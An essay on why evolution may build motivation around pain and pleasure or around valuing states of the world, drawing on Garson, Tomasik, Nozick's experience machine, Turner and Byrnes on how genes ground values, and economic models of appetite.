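# Why evolution may favour pain and pleasure over directly valuing the world, and how each can be manipulated

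## Wanting a feeling and wanting a state of the world

Motivation, which is whatever moves an animal to do one thing and not another, evolved just as eyes and teeth did. Two designs recur in writing on this history. In one, the animal seeks pleasures and avoids pains that natural selection has equipped it to feel. In the other, the animal cares about the state of the world as it perceives it, such as whether its young have eaten or a rival has gone. Real animals, including humans, may well combine the two, but the distinction matters because the designs fail in different ways and exploiting an animal requires a different method in each case.

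Selection favours whatever raises inclusive fitness, a measure of how well an organism's genes spread that counts the copies in its relatives as well as in its own offspring. Both designs respond to the same difficulty, which is that no animal can observe its inclusive fitness. A monkey choosing between two figs cannot see how many descendants each will help to produce, but it can taste sugar, and where its ancestors fed, a sweet fig was presumably ripe and rich in energy. Sweetness is therefore a proxy, something easier to detect than fitness that usually went with it in the ancestral environment. A child's cry is a proxy too. Crying does a child little harm in itself, but a crying child is often hungry, cold or hurt, and parents who responded would have had more children survive. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) describes humans as "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". People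 pursue concrete things that stood in for fitness in the past, such as their own happiness or other people's.

Genes can use a proxy by attaching a reward signal to it. A reward signal is a hard-wired response, such as pain or pleasure, to certain bodily or sensory events, and it changes what the animal does later. Sweetness gives the monkey pleasure, so it goes back to that tree. The cry distresses the parent, who next time tries whatever ended the distress before. This kind of learning doesn't require a sophisticated mind. In Tomasik's example, a crayfish that receives shocks in one part of its tank learns to avoid that part.

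A signal can change an animal's behaviour without being something the animal wants. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, explains how philosophers distinguish instrumental from ultimate desires. A desire is instrumental if the agent has it only because it believes that satisfying it will help satisfy another desire. Any other desire is ultimate, meaning that the agent wants the thing for its own sake. An agent can have several ultimate desires, these can conflict, and an instrumental desire can become ultimate.

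Reward seeking means having one's own pleasure and freedom from pain as one's only ultimate desires. Direct valuing means having an ultimate desire about a state of the world outside one's own feelings. Suppose Tom and Ruth each get up at three in the morning to feed a crying baby. Tom, a reward seeker, wants his own distress to end and believes that feeding the baby will end it. Ruth, who values directly, wants the baby to be well. They behave the same way until someone offers them earplugs that completely block out the crying. Tom then has reason to use the earplugs instead of feeding the baby, unless he expects to lie awake feeling guilty. Ruth does not, because the earplugs would do nothing for the baby.

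### Three questions

"She does it for the reward" can be a claim about what she ultimately wants, whether a feeling or a state of the world, or about how she came to want it. Treating these as a single claim causes a good deal of confusion. A desire can come from genes, from other people's teaching or example, or from reward. A reward-trained value is a desire for something in the world that formed because reward followed that thing.

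The remark could also be about what in her detects that she has succeeded. This can be a sensor, such as a taste bud that responds to a fixed cue, or a belief based on a world model, the agent's learned picture of how things are and what causes what. Cognitive assessment means judging how good a situation is from learned beliefs rather than from a fixed sensory cue.

These answers can be combined in many ways. A monkey that wants figs for their own sake may have come to want them through years of enjoying their sweetness. Ruth wants the baby to be well, but in the dark she may have to judge by whether the crying stops. A pure reward seeker can also have feelings that depend on its beliefs. Tomasik describes an animal that feels relief when it comes to believe that it is safe from predators, though its sensory input has not changed. So evidence that an agent responds to beliefs is not, by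 itself, evidence that it values anything beyond its own feelings.

Each answer also gives a manipulator something different to aim at.

| Question | Answer | The manipulator's target |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent ultimately want? | A feeling | The feeling itself: supply it by some cheaper route, as a drug does |
| | An external state | Beliefs about means: sell the parent a useless tonic for the child |
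| How did the want get there? | Genes | The gap between past and present: offer something new that an inherited want treats as the old thing |
| | Reward | The pairing: make reward follow an object of the manipulator's choosing |
| | Other people | The teaching: pass on a want that serves the teacher |
| What registers success? | A sensor | The cue: imitate the sweetness or the cry |
| | A belief | The evidence: report that the child is safe when it is not |

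Every agent has an answer to all three questions, so it can be attacked in at least three places. One such attack is wireheading, which means producing a reward signal without the event it evolved to track. Another is the parasitic meme, an idea or practice that spreads from person to person while lowering the fitness of those who adopt it.

### Two kinds of hedonism

Psychological hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain move us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes it as an empirical thesis about motives, distinct from ethical hedonism, the claim that only pleasure has worth. The most famous statement of psychological hedonism is Jeremy Bentham's remark that pain and pleasure are mankind's "two sovereign masters". Garson argues that this remark has two meanings and that philosophers have mostly noticed only one.

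On that familiar reading, which Garson calls inferential hedonism, people ultimately want only their own hedonic states, that is, pleasure and the absence of pain. They also want things like a warm meal, a soft bed or a friend's recovery, but they reach those wants by a kind of inference, from the belief that satisfying them will bring pleasure. Tom fits this description at three in the morning.

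Garson calls the other reading reinforcement hedonism. On this reading, people may ultimately want anything, but an ultimate desire persists only because it is associated with pleasure, even if the person has no belief about that association. Unlike inferential hedonism, which is about what people ultimately want, it is about why those desires persist. It is not about how they all arose, since Garson allows that some may be innate.

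This is why reinforcement hedonism leaves room for direct valuing. Suppose that looking after her baby has regularly pleased Ruth, and that the pleasure has strengthened her desire that the baby be well. The desire is about the baby. If she came to believe that the next feed would bring her no pleasure, she would still get up for it, because her desire doesn't depend on a belief about pleasure. On Garson's account, a real and lasting break in the association between the desire and pleasure would undo the desire. Garson compares the process to natural selection working on a population of desires, in which those associated with pleasure survive and the others die out. We don't conclude that the monkey wants fitness because selection for fitness shaped its appetite for figs, and we have no better reason to conclude that Ruth wants pleasure because pleasure selected her desire.

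As evidence, Garson cites an experiment in which the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it nauseous some hours later. The rat kept seeking sugar water until it tasted the drink again and at once felt sick. Dickinson concludes that animals have two systems for controlling behaviour. One consists of reflexes and habits tied to bodily needs, and the other works with goals and beliefs about causes and can generate goals that serve no bodily need. Pleasure and pain connect the two systems by raising or lowering the value of a goal, without being the goal themselves.

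Garson admits that the experiment does not decide between the two hedonisms. An inferential hedonist can say that the rat expected pleasure, tasted the drink and revised its expectation. Garson therefore defends the reinforcement reading with separate arguments against inferential hedonism. The main one, from the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, is that parents who directly want their children's welfare are more reliable carers.

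Reinforcement hedonism also has to explain desires that are never satisfied, such as a lifelong wish for world peace. Garson answers that imagining the satisfaction can be pleasant enough to sustain the desire. This accounts for some difficult cases, such as a person who enjoys imagining revenge but knows that taking it would be no fun. It also makes the theory harder to test, because it is easy to assume that people have pleasant imaginings but hard to count them. Garson does say it would count against the theory if one cause, perhaps dopamine signalling, turned out to produce both pleasure and the strengthening of desire, while the pleasure itself did nothing to strengthen the desire.

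The objection Garson takes most seriously is that pleasure may not be the only thing that sustains ultimate desires. Garson has no argument that it is the only one and leaves the question to experiment. The answer hardly matters for explaining reward-trained values, which requires only the weaker and much more believable claim that reward can shape some desires for things other than the agent's own feelings.

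### Rewards from raw input and rewards from beliefs

Neither form of hedonism covers what registers success, so Tomasik's essay is more useful here. He discusses why organisms and machines do or do not fake their own rewards, and mainly contrasts rewards computed from raw input with rewards computed from beliefs about the world.

Sugar is his example. The nerve circuits that make sugar taste good amount to a very simple model of the world, and a convincing artificial sweetener defeats them. A richer model contains the facts that both sugar and sweeteners exist, that the packet in front of me has the word "artificial" on it, and that labels are generally accurate. An agent whose reward depended on this richer model would not count the sweetener as sugar. (Tomasik offers the case as an illustration and reports no experiment.)

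An agent can have a world model without having belief-based rewards. A monkey might use an excellent mental map of the forest to plan its route to a fig tree while its reward remained a sweet taste. In the artificial version, called model-based reinforcement learning, a program builds a model to collect a simple reward more efficiently, such as the dots in Pac-Man. In Tomasik's belief-based design, the reward is a function of what the model represents, so the agent tries to make the world a certain way and not merely to collect sensations. He regards the two designs as ends of a continuum.

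He also writes the difference between selfish and unselfish versions as a pair of formulas. A belief-based egoist maximises its own expected rewards over time, with later rewards discounted:

utility = my happiness = Σₜ (discount factorₜ × rewardₜ)

A parent might instead maximise something like this:

utility = 1 × my happiness + 0.5 × happiness of child 1 + 0.5 × happiness of child 2

The weights are made up. The parental formula gives the children's happiness its own term in the sum, so it doesn't count only through the parent's feelings. Rewards can depend on beliefs under either formula, but only the parental formula describes valuing something directly.

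Belief-based rewards can also be faked. Tomasik says that a person who expects to go to heaven gets a reward from the belief whether or not it is true. But such rewards have some protection because nobody can adopt a belief at will. An animal running from a predator cannot decide that it is relaxing on a beach. Raw-input rewards have a similar protection, since reading the label does not stop a diet drink from tasting sweet. Philosophers of mind call this encapsulation, meaning that changing an agent's beliefs does not change the output of a mental process. The two designs can therefore give conflicting results in the same person, who tastes sugar while knowing that there is none.

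### Butler's argument and Sober's reply

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English clergyman, tried to refute the idea that people want only pleasure. He compared eating food with swallowing a stone, and argued that we could not enjoy the food more than the stone unless we had more appetite for it. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, reconstructs the argument in two steps. First, some things please us only because they satisfy a desire we already had for them. Second, we therefore sometimes desire the thing itself, as distinct from the pleasure it brings.

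Sober (1992) replied that Butler's premises concern what people want, whereas hedonism concerns why they want it. Tilley elaborates that pleasure comes after the desire, as Butler says, but an expectation of pleasure may have come first and produced the desire. Tom, for example, wants the baby fed because he expects relief, and he gets that relief after feeding it. Butler's premise is true of Tom even though he is a thorough hedonist.

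In 1751 the Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to close the gap by arguing that if the pleasure depends on the desire, nobody can expect the pleasure before having the desire. Tilley rejects this repair too. One weakness is that a person can expect a pleasure before the conditions for it are in place, and can expect it mistakenly. Someone who has never cared about gardening, for example, may foresee that he would come to love it, and take it up for that reason.

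Butler's premise covers only some pleasures. As Tilley notes, a cool breeze or a colourful sunset can please someone who had no prior desire for it. Hard-wired reward signals seem to be pleasures of this sort. The sweetness of a fig can please someone who had no appetite for figs, and may create that appetite.

Tilley thinks Butler's argument still blocks an inference that persuades many people of hedonism. They notice that getting what they want pleases them and conclude that they wanted it for the pleasure. But if satisfying a desire is itself what pleases them, they would feel pleasure whatever they had wanted, so the pleasure isn't evidence of what the desire was for. Garson thinks reinforcement hedonism is compatible with both Butler's point and Bentham's remark about sovereign masters, because pleasure can govern which desires last without being what those desires are for.

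### The experience machine

Earplugs are a crude test for telling Tom from Ruth, and a thought experiment offers a better one. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences in advance, but once inside you don't know you are in the tank. In a version from 1989, the choice is for the rest of your life. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and took the refusal to show that we care about more than how things feel from the inside. He also described a man who is happy because he never finds out that his wife has affairs and that his children, who seem loving, detest him. Nozick says the man wants their love to be real, not merely to take pleasure in it.

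The machine is a sharper test than it may look, because it supplies beliefs as well as feelings. Anything in a person that registers success, whether a sensor or a belief, will register it in the tank. Only the actual state of the world is missing. If someone refuses to enter for that reason, she wanted that state of the world itself and used her beliefs only to judge whether she had achieved it.

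Tomasik explains the refusal with his parental formula, using a machine that would make you believe your family was happy when it was not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent and two children are each at 10, for a total of 10 + 5 + 5 = 20. In the machine, the parent would rise to 16 and the neglected children would fall to 2, for a total of 16 + 1 + 1 = 18. Plugging in is therefore a loss by the parent's current beliefs. Once inside, the parent would believe the children were still at 10, and the total by those beliefs would be 16 + 5 + 5 = 26. The parent refuses because they choose before their beliefs change.

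In Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 66 of 79 students (about 84%) preferred reality when given Nozick's scenario. The main rival explanation for such refusals is status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. To isolate this bias, Weijers had asked other students in 2011 whether a stranger named Boris should connect to a machine permanently. In one version, Boris had already spent half his time in a machine, so neither option kept his life as it was, and 75 of 124 students (60%) thought he should connect. When Boris had no such history, 45 of 93 (48%) thought so. The difference of 12 percentage points suggests that status quo bias explains some of the refusals, but only a modest share, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

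The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked 24 people to imagine that they were already in a machine and that their real life was in a maximum-security prison. Only 3 chose to leave, which is the source of the 13% figure that people cite.

The gap is bigger between the 84% who wanted reality for themselves and the roughly even split over Boris, although the comparison is rough because the samples and wording differed. Choosing for a stranger also removes one's own family from consideration. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that some people refused the machine because they had responsibilities to others, or could not ignore a husband and son. It treats such answers as a failure to follow the rules of the thought experiment, which asks only what would be good for the person choosing. But these answers are what we would expect if people value something beyond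 their own feelings.

A hedonist still has two replies. The first, which the encyclopedia attributes to Silverstein, is that pleasure lies behind the formation of every desire, including the desire for reality. That may be true, but it is a claim about where desires come from, and Ruth could agree with it. The second is that people refuse the tank because the thought of it is unpleasant now, much as some people avoid the dentist although they would be better off going. This reply does bear on what people want, since a person escaping a present dread is seeking reward. A questionnaire will have trouble ruling it out, because someone who cared directly about her children would dread the tank too.

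## Why genes can specify a signal more easily than a fact about the world

Parents who want their children to be well, as Ruth does, presumably bring up more of them than parents who don't care, so selection would favour that desire. But in 2022 Alex Turner, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, argued that genes very probably can't specify it directly, for example through a circuit that gave Ruth pleasure whenever she believed her baby was safe and distress whenever she believed it was in danger. Such a circuit would have to connect to the neurons that carry those beliefs, and the genome doesn't determine which neurons those will be.

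### The argument from location

The argument comes down to four premises:

1. An animal's genome is complete before its brain has learned anything.
2. Concepts such as "my child is safe" form through learning, in neurons that differ unpredictably from one brain to the next.
3. Sensory signals enter the brain at places that are much the same in every member of a species.
4. Genes can hard-wire a reward only to activity at a predictable place.

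If all four are true, genes can wire rewards to sensory cues but not to learned concepts.

Nobody disputes that the genome comes first, and where sensory signals enter the brain is well established. The claim about learned concepts needs more support. Turner bases it on the view that the cortex starts out with largely random connections between neighbouring neurons. The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain and probably holds most of a person's world model. Experience then organises those connections differently in different people. Even the broad region that handles language varies from person to person, so the neurons for a single concept presumably vary more.

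The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs and the brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, so genes can't list the connections one by one. This alone doesn't show that a signal is easier to specify than a fact about the world, because short instructions can produce a large and detailed structure. The argument also needs the claim that no such instructions reliably connect a reward circuit to the right concept.

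Turner came to the problem from artificial intelligence, where an engineer might want a program that values trees. The program will learn what trees are during training, but the engineer can't write code beforehand that reads its estimate of how many trees there are, because nobody knows where in the network the concept will form or how the network will encode it. The same difficulty applies to genes and a brain that has not yet learned.

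Genes influence the whole brain and therefore every concept in it, but he argues that they can't specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death. He makes the same argument about thinking about one's family, suspecting a swindle or believing that someone has higher status.

Genes could specify a detector for cute faces, because the cells that carry signals out of the eye sit in a predictable place where a hard-wired circuit could connect to them. The circuit could trigger a reward in response to a rough pattern of big eyes and round cheeks without representing a baby, let alone the parent's own baby. A doll or a puppy might set it off, while the parent's own baby would not in a dark room. Genes could add detectors for crying and for the smell of a newborn's head, but no set of such detectors can establish that "my child is safe", since a quiet, cute child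 can still be about to fall down the stairs.

### How a crude cue can lead to a value

The cute-face detector can still help to produce a desire about a real child. Ruth's world model already represents this particular baby as existing even when the light is off. If the pleasure of seeing the face strengthens a desire about the baby, as reinforcement hedonism allows, she ends up with a reward-trained value whose object no gene specified. This depends on the face she keeps seeing regularly being her child's.

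A cue can also train a new detector. In filial imprinting, the best-known case, a gosling learns to follow an object it sees during a critical period 13 to 16 hours after hatching. The object is almost always its mother, but goslings separated from her have imprinted on other animals, boots and boxes. AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes suggests a mechanism for this in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025).

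The gosling hatches with a crude visual detector for anything roughly mother-like. It also has a trainable circuit, which Byrnes calls an assessor, that receives detailed visual information and sends a single score to the innate circuits. Whenever the crude detector fires during the critical period, it sends the assessor a correction to score whatever is in view highly. The assessor adjusts its connections until the sight of this particular goose produces a high score. When the period ends, the corrections stop and the assessor keeps its settings. From then on, innate circuits reward the gosling for being near, and looking at, whatever scores highly, and can also reward it for planning to get there.

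In this scheme, genes specify where the assessor's output line runs, and training determines what activates it, so genes don't have to locate the neurons that represent the mother. The location premise still holds, but it is less restrictive than it seemed, because an innate circuit can respond to something learned as long as the signal for it arrives at a predictable place.

Byrnes calls this account plausible but says he hasn't read the literature deeply enough to know whether it is correct. He has also stressed that it concerns geese, and presumes that human family bonds work differently in many ways. A commenter objected that if an animal's learned concepts change as it grows, an assessor has to keep learning or lose accuracy. An assessor that stops learning after three hours can't adjust to such changes, so the gosling's early picture of its mother has to remain good enough.

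### A learning brain and the circuits that train it

The imprinting sketch applies a general account that Byrnes sets out most fully in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (updated 2025). He divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random connections and learns within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify. It supplies innate rewards, such as those for eating when hungry, and sends signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

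The reaction to spiders is an example of how the two parts interact. Byrnes supposes that a circuit in the brainstem responds to skittering shapes and makes a person jittery. The circuit makes mistakes, since a centipede sets it off and a venomous spider that sits still may not. People also feel jittery when they hear there is a spider behind them, even though they see no such shape. Byrnes explains this with a learning circuit that takes in activity from the world model and learns to predict the innate reaction. Each time the brainstem reacts to a spider, the predictor adjusts so that thoughts like the person's current one will produce a stronger output. In time, the thought of a spider is enough to make the person jittery.

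If the spider turned up while the person was daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the predictor might wrongly learn to trigger alarm at thoughts of her. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem circuit prevents this by also seizing the person's attention, which interrupts the daydream before the predictor adjusts.

Another of his sketches explains fear of strangers. A small child has innate detectors for the presence of an adult, which trigger fear by default. If the stranger stays, plays nicely and nothing bad happens, the child relaxes, and the predictors learn to expect that. At the next visit the innate detectors still register an adult, but the predictors now indicate safety, and the fear circuit follows their output. So an innate reaction comes to depend on who the visitor is, which genes could not have specified.

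Ruth's desire is about how her baby is doing, so a mechanism for it also needs some indication of what another creature feels. Byrnes's account of this is more speculative. Suppose a predictor has learned to trigger a cringe when someone punches me in the stomach. The neural activity for "his stomach is getting punched" partly overlaps with the activity for "my stomach is getting punched", so seeing someone else get punched produces a weaker version of the same signal. Byrnes adds an innate flag that becomes active when an animal perceives or thinks about another member of its species. With both signals, the Steering Subsystem could respond to the feeling as somebody else's. That response could be envy or spite as well as kindness. Byrnes says he is very sure of the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about this account of how we read other people's feelings, and much less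 sure of the particular social instincts he bases on it.

None of this refutes the location premise. The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still starts from it, under the name of the "symbol grounding problem", the problem of connecting unlabelled learned concepts to the right innate reactions. The newer work weakens a conclusion that readers might draw from Turner, that genes can use only simple sights, sounds and tastes, but it is theory rather than an experimental test. Finding an innate circuit that responded to a learned concept, even though no cue had ever trained the connection, would be evidence against the premise itself.

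There may also be many innate signals. A neuroscience writer who endorses Byrnes's picture in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposed in 2016 that evolution probably built many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. Even if each cue is crude, a combination of many can be precise.

### Could genes find the concept anyway?

One objection to Turner's argument is that concepts may form in a predictable layout. The neurons that detect edges develop in the same visual area in nearly everyone. Perhaps shape detectors form at a fixed distance from them, and the concept of a person at a fixed distance from those, so that genes could locate the concept by its position. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth divide up their functions very differently. A circuit built for the usual layout would connect to the wrong neurons in a blind person,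 who should then care less about other people. Blind people care as much as anyone, so he infers that no such circuit matters much in sighted people either. His reply seems right about fixed positions but is less conclusive about layouts in general, because blindness could move many functions without disturbing whatever relation a circuit relied on.

A reward circuit might also pick out a concept by example. For the concept of a tree, genes could encode a few rough tree-like patterns, and once the brain had developed, the circuit could connect to whichever neurons responded to them most strongly. For death, the examples might be what follows severe illness, what resembles dreamless sleep and what leaves an animal unable to act. This challenges the fourth premise, since the circuit would find its target neurons by what they respond to rather than by where they are. Turner accepts that this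 could work in principle but doubts that it works for abstract concepts, partly because several of the examples are themselves learned concepts that genes would also have to specify.

At first he thought there was less than a 4% chance that evolution had found a workaround of this sort for thoughts about other people. After talking to another researcher, he put the chance that genes access several interesting mental events at about 8%, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of arguments from the 1950s about innate behaviour. The biologist Lehrman had objected to Lorenz's claim that chicks peck by instinct, citing research that traced pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg. The example is a good reason not to call a behaviour innate too quickly, but it is weak evidence about concepts because pecking is a movement.

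A more damaging objection is that when newer brain regions evolved, they attached to older circuits that already tracked the state of the body. Animals were finding food, avoiding danger and reproducing long before any of them had a cortex. For example, Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that seems to respond to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. On this view, the cortex learns to predict bodily signals, which ties its concepts to states that matter for survival. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can start the body's fear response.

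Turner conceded that he should have discussed this, and expects that some of it happens. But he asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts, and didn't see how bodily variables would make love of family any easier to specify. The concession still matters, because it means genes can attach rewards to the whole internal state of the body as well. But hunger has a circuit at a predictable place, whereas the brain had to learn to connect a man with a weapon to the fear response.

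Nearly everyone comes to care about family and food, which would be odd if genes had no influence on either. Turner accepts that his view has to explain this, and thinks the explanation is how brains learn from simple rewards. Babies have baby faces, food has a taste, and relatives are usually nearby during childhood, so brains with similar rewards in similar surroundings will tend to form similar values. He also points out that people don't value inclusive fitness in the abstract, which fits his explanation because no particular sight or taste goes with it. If he is right, unusual surroundings should lead to mistakes, as when a gosling follows a boot instead of its mother.

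### The dispute over heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that this account gives genes too small a role. Human values vary, and genetic differences are associated with much of the variation. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, in which the average heritability was 0.49 and the family environment that siblings share typically had negligible effects. He says political values are about 40% heritable, and that moral and religious values are heritable too. Miller argues that if genes supplied only a handful of crude rewards at birth, their influence should fade as experience builds up. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

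What such figures show depends on what heritability is. Gamma and Liebrenz, in *Rethinking heritability*, give the definition used in behavioural genetics, which is a ratio of variances in a population:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance in the trait

A heritability of 0.4 for political values means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in those values within the population studied, not that genes determine 40% of each person's politics. Nor does low heritability mean that genes play little part. Genes build our fingers, but if most differences in the number of fingers come from accidents, finger number has low heritability. Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure of complex human behavioral processes*, go further and deny that heritability measures the relative contribution of nature and nurture at all. Even if they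 are wrong, heritability doesn't show how genes affect a trait. Genes that make a person tall make basketball more rewarding to play without encoding a concept of basketball.

Byrnes accepts the twin studies and still thinks that people learn their goals and preferences. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (reinforcement learning), he argues that the two claims support each other. People inherit somewhat different innate rewards, and as they try out many ways of thinking and living over the years, they tend to keep the ones that suit those rewards. On this account, the effect of genes should often grow with age, because adults have had more chances than children to find what suits them.

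He also explains why parents have so little lasting influence. A parent may praise a child a few times a day, without knowing what the child is thinking, and the child may not even enjoy the praise. A child who finds defiant thoughts pleasant gets that reward at the exact moment of having one, perhaps 3,000 times a day. (Byrnes admits that nobody yet knows what sort of innate reward would favour defiance.)

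Miller also argues that genes build spines and hearts without scanning finished ones, so they do not need to scan a finished brain for its concept of death. But no other hard-wired part has to locate the spine after years of learning, and Turner agrees that selection can favour people who avoid dying. Miller and Turner disagree partly about what it means to encode a fear. Miller thinks a jumping spider whose extra eyes watch for predators behind it has a fear of death in its anatomy, while Turner is asking about a circuit that detects a thought.

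The other argument comes from brain imaging, which shows genetic influence throughout the cortex. This rules out a cortex that is blank at every scale, but it is compatible with genes setting the large-scale wiring, and so biasing which patterns each region learns, while the local connections start out random. Some of Miller's evidence should make us expect more inherited structure than "a few crude rewards" suggests, but none of it identifies a gene or set of genes that attaches a reward directly to a learned concept.

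### How a want arrives and what it is for

Turner's argument makes it very unlikely that genes install direct valuing by attaching a reward to a ready-made concept of the child's safety. Direct valuing could still develop more slowly, through cues and learning. Ruth and Tom may both have started by finding the baby's face pleasing and its cry distressing, but Ruth may have come to want her baby to be well, and Tom to want some quiet. The four premises don't establish which outcome is more common.

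Even if genes can supply only feelings, it doesn't follow that feelings are what animals ultimately want, and the argument may even count against that conclusion. To have his own pleasure as an ultimate desire, Tom needs some idea of his future pleasure, which is as much a learned concept as "my child is safe". If he has that desire, he had to learn it, just as Ruth had to learn hers. Turner's list of thoughts that genes can't detect also includes thoughts about manipulating one's rewards.

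Byrnes also denies that a brain trained by rewards must choose actions by predicting rewards. In his view, whether Carol takes cocaine depends on whether the thought of taking it appeals to her when it occurs to her. This is a separate question from whether cocaine would bring her future reward, or whether she expects it to.

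## Why evolution rewards intermediate goods and weighs them on one scale

Turner's argument is about what genes can specify, but suppose they could specify anything, including a desire to have as many surviving descendants as possible. An animal that perfectly understood how its actions affect its descendants would need no other desire. Real animals have imperfect knowledge, so they can leave more descendants if they also want things like food, warmth and sex for their own sake. Economists have done most of the formal work on why this is so.

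### Offspring come too late and too rarely

An animal that eats rich food in autumn can store fat, live through the winter, mate in spring and produce young in summer. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Thou Art Godshatter*, uses this chain to explain why such food tastes good. Before humans and their close ancestors, no brain could foresee the whole chain. But if fat and sugar are pleasant, an animal only has to learn which prey is tastiest or how to get more apples off the tree. A useful reward signal therefore comes soon after the animal acts, even though the effect on reproduction can take months.

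A mother also has too few offspring to learn from them which choices help her reproduce. The economist Arthur Robson made this point in 2001, as Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) note in *Information, evolution and utility*. Suppose that eating a certain root raises the chance that a pregnancy succeeds from 50% to 60%, a large benefit. To detect the difference by ordinary statistical standards, a mother would have to compare nearly 400 pregnancies with the root and as many without it. She will have perhaps ten pregnancies, but she will eat thousands of meals and taste each one within seconds. Cold and injury give equally quick feedback.

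An animal could avoid this problem if it didn't have to learn the link. Yudkowsky grants that an animal born wanting only to spread its genes, and knowing that fatty food usually helps, would eat without any appetite. It would also stop eating fat once fat became harmful. But biologists worked out inclusive fitness only in the last century, and genes have little access to concepts. Animals had also been learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan well, so when planning evolved, it served the existing rewards. Replacing them would have taken many coordinated changes at once, and selection works by small steps.

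The historical argument explains why appetites persisted after animals evolved the ability to plan, but it doesn't show whether appetites still benefit an animal that plans. To find out, we need a model of an animal that can reason about its prospects but sometimes gets them wrong.

### An animal that misreads its chances

Samuelson and Swinkels consider an animal with a single decision, whether to eat. Its probability of succeeding (surviving long enough to reproduce, say) is p if it eats and q if it refuses. Eating may be dangerous because a rival guards the food, and refusing may be dangerous because of a drought. The animal doesn't know p or q, but it estimates each from the evidence it has.

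Its choice depends on its utility, which in economics is a number that ranks options and need not be a feeling. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. Eating also has a utility of its own, y, whether or not success follows. The model then needs only two quantities:

true advantage of eating: Δ = p − q

estimated advantage of eating: δ = (estimate of p) − (estimate of q)

The animal eats when y + δ > 0. If y is zero, it eats only when it thinks eating will improve its chances. If y is positive, it also sometimes eats when it thinks eating will slightly harm them.

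Success is most likely when y is set so that Δ averages zero over all the cases in which δ = −y. The animal is then undecided exactly when eating and refusing are equally good on average. If its estimates are sound, this happens at δ = 0, so y should be zero and the animal should care only about success. If its estimates are wrong at δ = 0, an appetite can correct for the error.

In one of the paper's examples, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal observes it perfectly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's evidence about q is worthless, so its estimate is also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When the two options look equal, p is 1/2 on average and q is 1/3, so the animal ought to eat. The best appetite is y = 1/3. The animal succeeds 50% of the time without any appetite and about 52.5% of the time with this one. If it knew both probabilities,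 it would succeed 55.6% of the time. So a crude liking for food recovers almost half of what the animal loses through ignorance.

The result assumes that the animal turns all its evidence into estimates by the same rule, however reliable each piece is. Nobody thinks brains are quite that rigid, but Samuelson and Swinkels defend the assumption as a simplification of the fact that selection can easily make an animal like carrots a little more but can't easily build in knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does. As long as the animal's reasoning is coarse compared with the variety of situations it faces, some of its estimates will be wrong and some appetites will help.

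The size of an appetite need not match the importance of the thing it is for. An animal that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it doesn't also need to enjoy courtship. The best size depends on the error the animal makes when it is close to undecided, which can differ from its average error. Suppose an animal estimates the advantage of eating at δ, and the true advantage is 0.1 + 0.5δ. When its estimate is 0.6, the animal is too optimistic, because the true advantage is 0.4. The true advantage is zero when the estimate is −0.2, so the best extra push to eat, y, is 0.2. If most of its estimates are around 0.6, this animal overrates food on average but still benefits from the push.

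The same reasoning can explain why a steak on the table is harder to resist than one in the freezer. Samuelson and Swinkels suppose that an ancestral hunter had fairly good information about whether today's hunt was too dangerous, but poor information about whether he could safely skip a meal, because a famine can follow many years of plenty. A single liking for steak can't suit both decisions. A strong liking sends him hunting on days when he should stay at home, and a weak one lets him turn down meat that is in front of him. A moderate liking, combined with discomfort at the sight of uneaten steak, does better. In one of their examples, the best push towards eating is 1/8 for steak he has yet to hunt and 3/8 for steak at hand, so the penalty for leaving visible steak uneaten is 1/4. On this account, temptation is useful and not merely a leftover from a time when food was scarcer.

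Some dangers give no useful feedback. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and is otherwise uneventful. They compare it with a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater ill. The mushroom is twice as likely to kill, but the eater usually survives and learns from the illness to avoid mushrooms, whereas the walker learns nothing until the snake bites. An inborn fear of snakes is therefore more useful than one of mushrooms. The numbers are invented, but the example fits the fact that people often fear snakes and rarely fear mushrooms.

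### Combining inherited and local information

Even an animal that reasons well can benefit from an appetite, because its ancestors' survival may have left information in its genes that it otherwise lacks. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) models this with a metaphor in which natural selection is a designer who knows the lasting facts about the environment and chooses the animal's preferences. The animal knows local facts, such as where food is today, but never learns the lasting ones directly. If its preferences have the right form, it can still make the best choice given both kinds of information.

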